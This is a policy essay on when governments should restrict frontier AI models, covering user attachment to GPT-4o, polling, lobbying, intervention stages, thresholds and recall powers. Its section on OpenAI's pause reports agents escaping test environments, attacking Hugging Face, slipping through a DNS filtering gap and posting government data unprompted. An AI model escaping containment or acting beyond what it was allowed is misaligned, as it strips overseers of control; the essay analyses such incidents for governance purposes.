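GPT-4o's defenders did not generally ask for fewer rules. Among the posts in Wu's study with a specific demand, 46% called on companies to explain their decisions or take responsibility for them, 42% asked for continued access to the model, and 12% wanted fairer transitions, for example with more notice. But 21% objected to changes in how the model behaved, including the safety switching that OpenAI introduced in September. These users might support a law that required six months' notice and oppose one that made chatbots less affectionate.

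Polls of the general public suggest the same. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy organisation, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. That year, Pew found that 62% of adults interacted with AI at least several times a week.

Together these figures imply a minimum level of support among users. Of every 100 adults, 80 want the rules and 38 are not frequent users. Even if all 38 want the rules, the other 42 supporters must be among the 62 frequent users, so at least 68% of frequent users want them. The minimum is lower for people who use chatbots. Pew found in early 2025 that 34% of adults had ever used ChatGPT, so at least 14 of those 34, or 41%, must have supported the rules. The true share is probably much higher, since it would be odd if every non-user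 agreed. However, the calculation combines separate surveys, and many of Pew's frequent users may have been thinking of little more than a voice assistant.

Support for rules in general may also disappear when a particular product is at stake. For instance, few TikTok users supported banning it. Gallup's question mentioned slower development, but not the loss of anything people already had. A regulator can reasonably expect most chatbot users to accept safety testing, but can learn little from these polls about how they would react to losing a chatbot.

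Users have so far done much less to influence AI law than the industry has. The vigil and the petition for GPT-4o were aimed at OpenAI, not at legislators. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light national rules over separate state laws, says it raised $125 million in 2025, the year before the midterm elections. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The industry is divided, however. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

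One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Advertisements from an affiliated group attacked his past work for Palantir, a company that supplies software to the immigration authorities. The group could have attacked his AI bill instead if it had thought voters wanted AI left alone. Its choice fits the polls and is a reason to doubt that politicians who hold back on AI are mainly afraid of its users, since they may instead be afraid of political spending by groups like Leading the Future.

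The fight over GPT-4o shows little about what users could do with a company's help, because they were fighting OpenAI. If a government threatened ChatGPT itself, OpenAI could put an appeal on every user's screen, as Uber and TikTok did. If 0.1% of its 1.2 billion weekly users responded, officials around the world would receive 1.2 million messages. That might not be enough, since Uber's appeal helped defeat New York's first cap but TikTok's did not stop Congress.

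## When to intervene on frontier systems

A regulator could stop a frontier system or set conditions on it at each of several stages in its development. Restricting a model before release takes nothing away from the public, because nobody outside the company depends on it yet, but officials also know less about what they are restricting. After release, the developer can ask users to defend the product, as OpenAI can with ChatGPT.

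| Point of intervention | What people know about the risk | Who bears the cost of a restriction | What the developer can undo if going ahead proves a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Forecasts from older and smaller models | The developer and its investors | Nearly everything; it can stop the run and delete the model |
| Before use inside the company | Tests of the model itself | The developer, whose staff must work with an older model | Staff access, but not what the model has already done |
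| Before limited release | Staff's experience and more tests | The developer and a few partners | Partners' access, within hours |
| Before general release | Partners' experience as well | The developer, and a public that has to wait | Everyone's access, with more disruption as dependence grows |
| Before publishing the weights | Often, how people have used a hosted version | Companies and researchers who want their own copy | Almost nothing |
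| After release | Actual harm, if somebody measures it | Users and businesses | Access to a hosted model, but not the harm so far |

A developer can test a model between stages of training or partway through one. In pretraining, the model learns from a vast amount of text, and in reinforcement learning it practises tasks and gets rewards for succeeding. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The ideal would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that it is hard to make one as rigorous for AI.

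Early restrictions can put developers at a disadvantage. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

The delay may gain the public much less time than Anthropic loses. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that it pushes back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). But whether a pause is worthwhile depends more on what people do during it than on how long it lasts. Anthropic also used the time to move staff to security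 work, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

### Which harms start when

A model can harm the people who use it, for example by encouraging a delusion. This harm grows with the number of users, but a company that hosts the model can still correct the model after many people have started using it. OpenAI took only days to reverse the update that made GPT-4o too flattering.

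Misuse doesn't require mass adoption. A few criminals can start using a model that is good at hacking on the day it is released, and they do the most damage before their targets patch their software. The American government suspended Fable 5 three days after its release because of this kind of danger.

Timing therefore has very different effects on f, the share of the harm that a late restriction can still prevent. Suppose a product would stay on the market for four years, but a regulator removes it after two. The growth rates below are invented.

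| How the harm develops | Harm in the first two years | Harm in the next two years | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months, as the number of users grows | 15 | 240 | 94% |
| Stays constant | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Halves every six months, as defenders catch up | 240 | 15 | 6% |

A regulator who waits two years can still prevent nearly all the harm in the first row but hardly any in the third. Waiting has drawbacks even in the first row, because by then the early users have already suffered and the other users depend on the product. Misuse that nobody can defend against, such as fake sexual images, is closer to the middle row.

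Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop it. This can begin inside the company developing the system, before the product has any users, so a restriction at release may come too late.

### OpenAI's pause

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped a test environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded. It stopped frontier models on its research computers from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let individual projects resume as it secured them. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold.

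Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" abilities in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" abilities needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. On 1 September, OpenAI rated a model, Astra, "Critical" for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model, with the right tools, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

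On 20 September an agent in another closed test environment reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numbers. Monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its latest models but kept ChatGPT and the service for business customers running.

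Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing other incidents from the summer. In one, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission's website and posted it elsewhere without being told to. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Training resumed on 1 October. In November, OpenAI described its safeguards at each stage in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company keeps models in closed environments during research. Once its own staff use them, it tests whether they behave as intended and monitors them closely.

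These incidents show that a model can act outside its developer's limits before release, though they did little damage compared with what people fear from loss of control, and the September escape was less serious than July's. A rule that applied only at release would have covered neither the escape nor the pause. The pause also took nothing away from ChatGPT's users, which is the main advantage of acting this early.

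OpenAI wrote in August that the new security measures had caused great expense and delays to its research, and that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The company decided for itself when to stop and when to start again, and it might decide differently if a competitor were about to overtake it. The episode is therefore better evidence that a pause is feasible than that companies will pause whenever they should.

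### Rules and proposals at each stage

Most current rules require developers to assess and report risks, and few let officials stop a model.

| Point | Current rules | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Before or during training | EU: the developer notifies the European Commission once it knows that a model will pass a computing threshold | Amodei: a risk assessment for each frontier run, and a government power to block it |
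| Before internal use | California: large developers send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | Amodei: a risk assessment, and a wait before the model may help to improve its successors |
| Before release | EU: tests and measures against systemic risks. California: a public report no later than the release | Amodei: compulsory outside tests, and a government power to block the release |
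| After release | EU: incident reports, and a power to withdraw a model. California, and New York from January 2027: incident reports | Amodei: a power to reverse a release |

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must test them, protect them from theft, reduce risks to society as a whole and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Most of these duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so they may largely not apply to a model that only the company's own researchers use.

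Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The amendments that EU institutions negotiated in 2026 were mainly about postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, and did not change these dates. Frontier models rarely stay in general use for the two extra years this allows. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT 18 months before the model's deadline. The extra time spares businesses a sudden change and probably reduces safety only slightly, unless a developer keeps an old model in use to avoid the rules.

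California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's deadline for reporting is 72 hours. Illinois has also passed a frontier law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety plans and incident reports. California's and New York's laws don't require state approval before a model is released. Those two laws and the EU's Act also don't treat publishing a model's weights as a separate step, although it is the hardest step to reverse.

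*Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) describes a provision under which evaluators independent of the developer would have to check frontier models for catastrophic risks. The state Senate passed it in July as part of a larger bill, but the House version omits it. The two chambers must agree by 5 January 2027 or start again.

The federal government has examined some models before release without a settled procedure. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that it required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July. The article questions the wisdom of such reviews and says that companies at least need to know in advance what standard they must meet. An unpredictable review also loses some of the benefit of happening before release, because a developer can't design a model to pass a test it hasn't seen.

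### Amodei's proposals

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) sets out principles for a federal law. He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the public would lose its benefits. His law would instead act at almost every stage.

Companies would assess a model's risks, including how well they can monitor and secure it, each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside each company to check that its safeguards work as described. Anthropic already has evaluators from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR and three other organisations that have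 begun similar work there. Both companies agreed to this voluntarily, so a law would matter mainly for their competitors, or if either company later changed its mind.

The most unusual proposal is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better successor without human involvement. He says no model can do this yet, but one may soon. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

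Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. Lifland estimates how much each version would delay two milestones, if companies kept to it until then:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty. Lifland supports the waiting period but considers it far too short, because he expects making such systems safe to take many years. If Amodei is right that companies can make the risks very small without an international agreement, a few months for testing may be enough.

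Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training, internal use or release if a model presents an "unacceptable risk", under a defined procedure. A draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress was narrower. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says it would let the government block a model's release or use only over a foreseeable and imminent risk. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Requiring the risk to be imminent could lead the government to act too late, as could Thierer's conditions for precaution. The November proposal avoids this problem but gives officials much more discretion.

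American companies also disagree about how far federal law should override state laws. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed copying the main state rules into federal law and then overriding the states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this "reverse federalism". Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. His version keeps more chances to correct a weak federal law, while OpenAI's would spare developers from following several sets of rules.

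### Computing power or number of users

A law that covers only some models needs a trigger. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and California's law covers models above 10^26. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and therefore before anyone uses the model.

The EU uses a different trigger for online platforms and search engines, based on their number of users. Rules with this kind of trigger take effect only after adoption. The Digital Services Act places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, starting four months after the Commission formally designates them. If a service has 45 million users on the day of its designation and that number doubles every six months, it will have about 71 million when the duties start.

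That delay is tolerable for harms that grow with the number of users. Computing power is a poor predictor of those harms, since a companion app might run on a small, inexpensive model and still have 50 million lonely users. The number of users is the wrong measure for misuse or loss of control, which can involve a model with no customers, as in OpenAI's September incident.

Computing power is also an imperfect sign of what a model can do. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 calculations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. In three years it would take about 3.7 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds, and it would be just as dangerous. Kolt and colleagues note that the computing used to train models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, a fixed threshold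 eventually covers many ordinary models as well.

Companies' own policies rely more on measured abilities than on computing power. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, uses computing thresholds, but its Preparedness Framework does not depend on them. Abilities are closer to what regulators care about, but nobody can measure them until the model has been trained. A sensible law could use computing power to decide which models need early tests, and the test results to decide what safeguards they need. User numbers could then trigger duties such as age checks. The AI Act partly combines these approaches, since the Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power because of its abilities or reach.

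### Objections to acting before release

Tests before release miss harms that appear only in use. OpenAI foresaw many misuses of GPT-2, but not the large amount of poor writing that people would publish for money. The UK government's 2023 paper *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* warns that new abilities and risks can appear while companies develop and deploy a model. A laboratory can ask a model to break into a test network, but it can't reproduce two years of a teenager's conversations with an AI companion. Early tests are therefore much better suited to detecting misuse and loss of control than emotional dependence, and they can't replace monitoring after release.

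Early requirements may also favour large companies. If outside tests cost $5 million, they would take 1% of revenue at a company earning $500 million and half at one earning $10 million. Partly for this reason, California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The legal publication Lawfare reports that start-ups say such exemptions do not really free them from the burden. A small company with rich investors can also train a powerful model while its revenue is still low enough for an exemption. Public funding for the tests would reduce the burden without exempting dangerous models, though officials might then face pressure to keep the tests cheap.

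A third complaint is that rivals abroad may not wait. Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way (Condon). In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) gives the precedent of American restrictions on stem-cell research in 2001, after which the United States fell behind. He contrasts this with the harm from social media after two decades of inaction.

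The strength of this argument depends on how long the delay is compared with the lead. The Chinese company Zhipu needed about five months to match an American model's hacking ability. Two weeks of tests would use up about a tenth of such a lead, and a 90-day delay more than half of it. Delays of several years would need an agreement with China, which is why Lifland wants the United States to seek one. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, have agreed to share information about AI's dangers, but that is far less than a joint slowdown. The argument is also weak against restrictions on consumer products, because an American rule on chatbots for children wouldn't slow research much, and a foreign company that wanted American customers would have to obey it too.

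### Does each new model give regulators a fresh chance?

Companies replace frontier models within months, and nobody outside the company depends on the next one yet. A regulator who missed the chance to set terms for the current model can set them for its successor, while users keep the old one. American officials similarly required only new cars to run on unleaded petrol. Amodei's proposed risk assessment for every new frontier model would make such decisions routine.

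Users' expectations carry over from one model to the next. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, many users compared it with GPT-4o and felt they had lost something. Businesses face a similar loss if their software depends on an ability that the new model lacks, and investors may have paid for a data centre expecting releases to continue. Adoption of earlier models can therefore make it harder to restrict the whole series, even before the latest model has any users.

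Restricting a new model before release is most useful for abilities that earlier models lack. If only the next model can attack well-protected networks by itself, a regulator can limit that ability without taking anything from ordinary customers. This helps less with a feature people already enjoy, such as an AI companion's affection, because they will notice when a new version lacks it. The old model must also be safe enough to keep. If it has the same fault, regulators have to restrict a product already in use as well.

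The opportunity to intervene between models may also shrink, because a company that uses each model to build the next has a reason to resist any gap between them. If releases came every few months, an annual review would miss several models, so reviews have to keep pace with releases to offer a new chance to intervene.

### Keeping later restrictions possible

Governments will sometimes discover a danger only after a model is released, whatever they do beforehand. Several measures would make it less disruptive to act at that point, and all of them are easier to arrange before many people depend on the model.

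In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few partners first and expands access as evidence accumulates. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic now do this with some models. If a fault appears while 50 companies have access, the developer can contact each of them directly. Staged release may give the partners an unfair advantage over competitors, and it will not catch harms that take years to develop. For hacking, however, a few months' head start can let the partners fix vulnerable software before criminals attack it.

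A notice period gives customers time to move before a model disappears. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users 15 days in February, while ByteDance gave people three months to move their companions. A law could require several months' notice when a company retires a model for commercial reasons but allow immediate withdrawal when the model is dangerous, because waiting would prolong the harm. That exception would need limits, or companies could call every unpopular retirement a safety measure.

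Customers also need another model to move to. Fable 5's suspension caused little disruption because Anthropic still offered older models. Regulators could require a developer to keep the previous version running for some months after each release, and require hospitals, banks and similar users to test regularly that their systems work with it. These requirements would cost money for computers and staff. A model from a second company gives better protection, since an older version from the same developer may have the same fault.

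Portable data makes it easier to switch providers. A business should be able to take its instructions, test cases and records in a form the new system can read, and an individual should be able to take old conversations. European data protection law already gives people a right to a copy of much of the personal data they have provided. But a file of old messages won't make a new AI companion behave like the old one, so portability will help an insurer more than someone grieving for a chatbot.

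Officials need the legal power to order a recall before they have a reason to use it. The AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. In the United States, the government had to act against Fable 5 with export controls, which were poorly suited to the purpose. Amodei wrote in June that releases of frontier models that fail high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

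A law written for the purpose could name the agency that decides, the evidence it needs and how soon a court must review the order. Officials may hesitate to act if they can only shut everything down at once, so the law could also let the agency withdraw one function or version at a time. Hospitals and other essential users might keep a restricted service for a few weeks while they switch.
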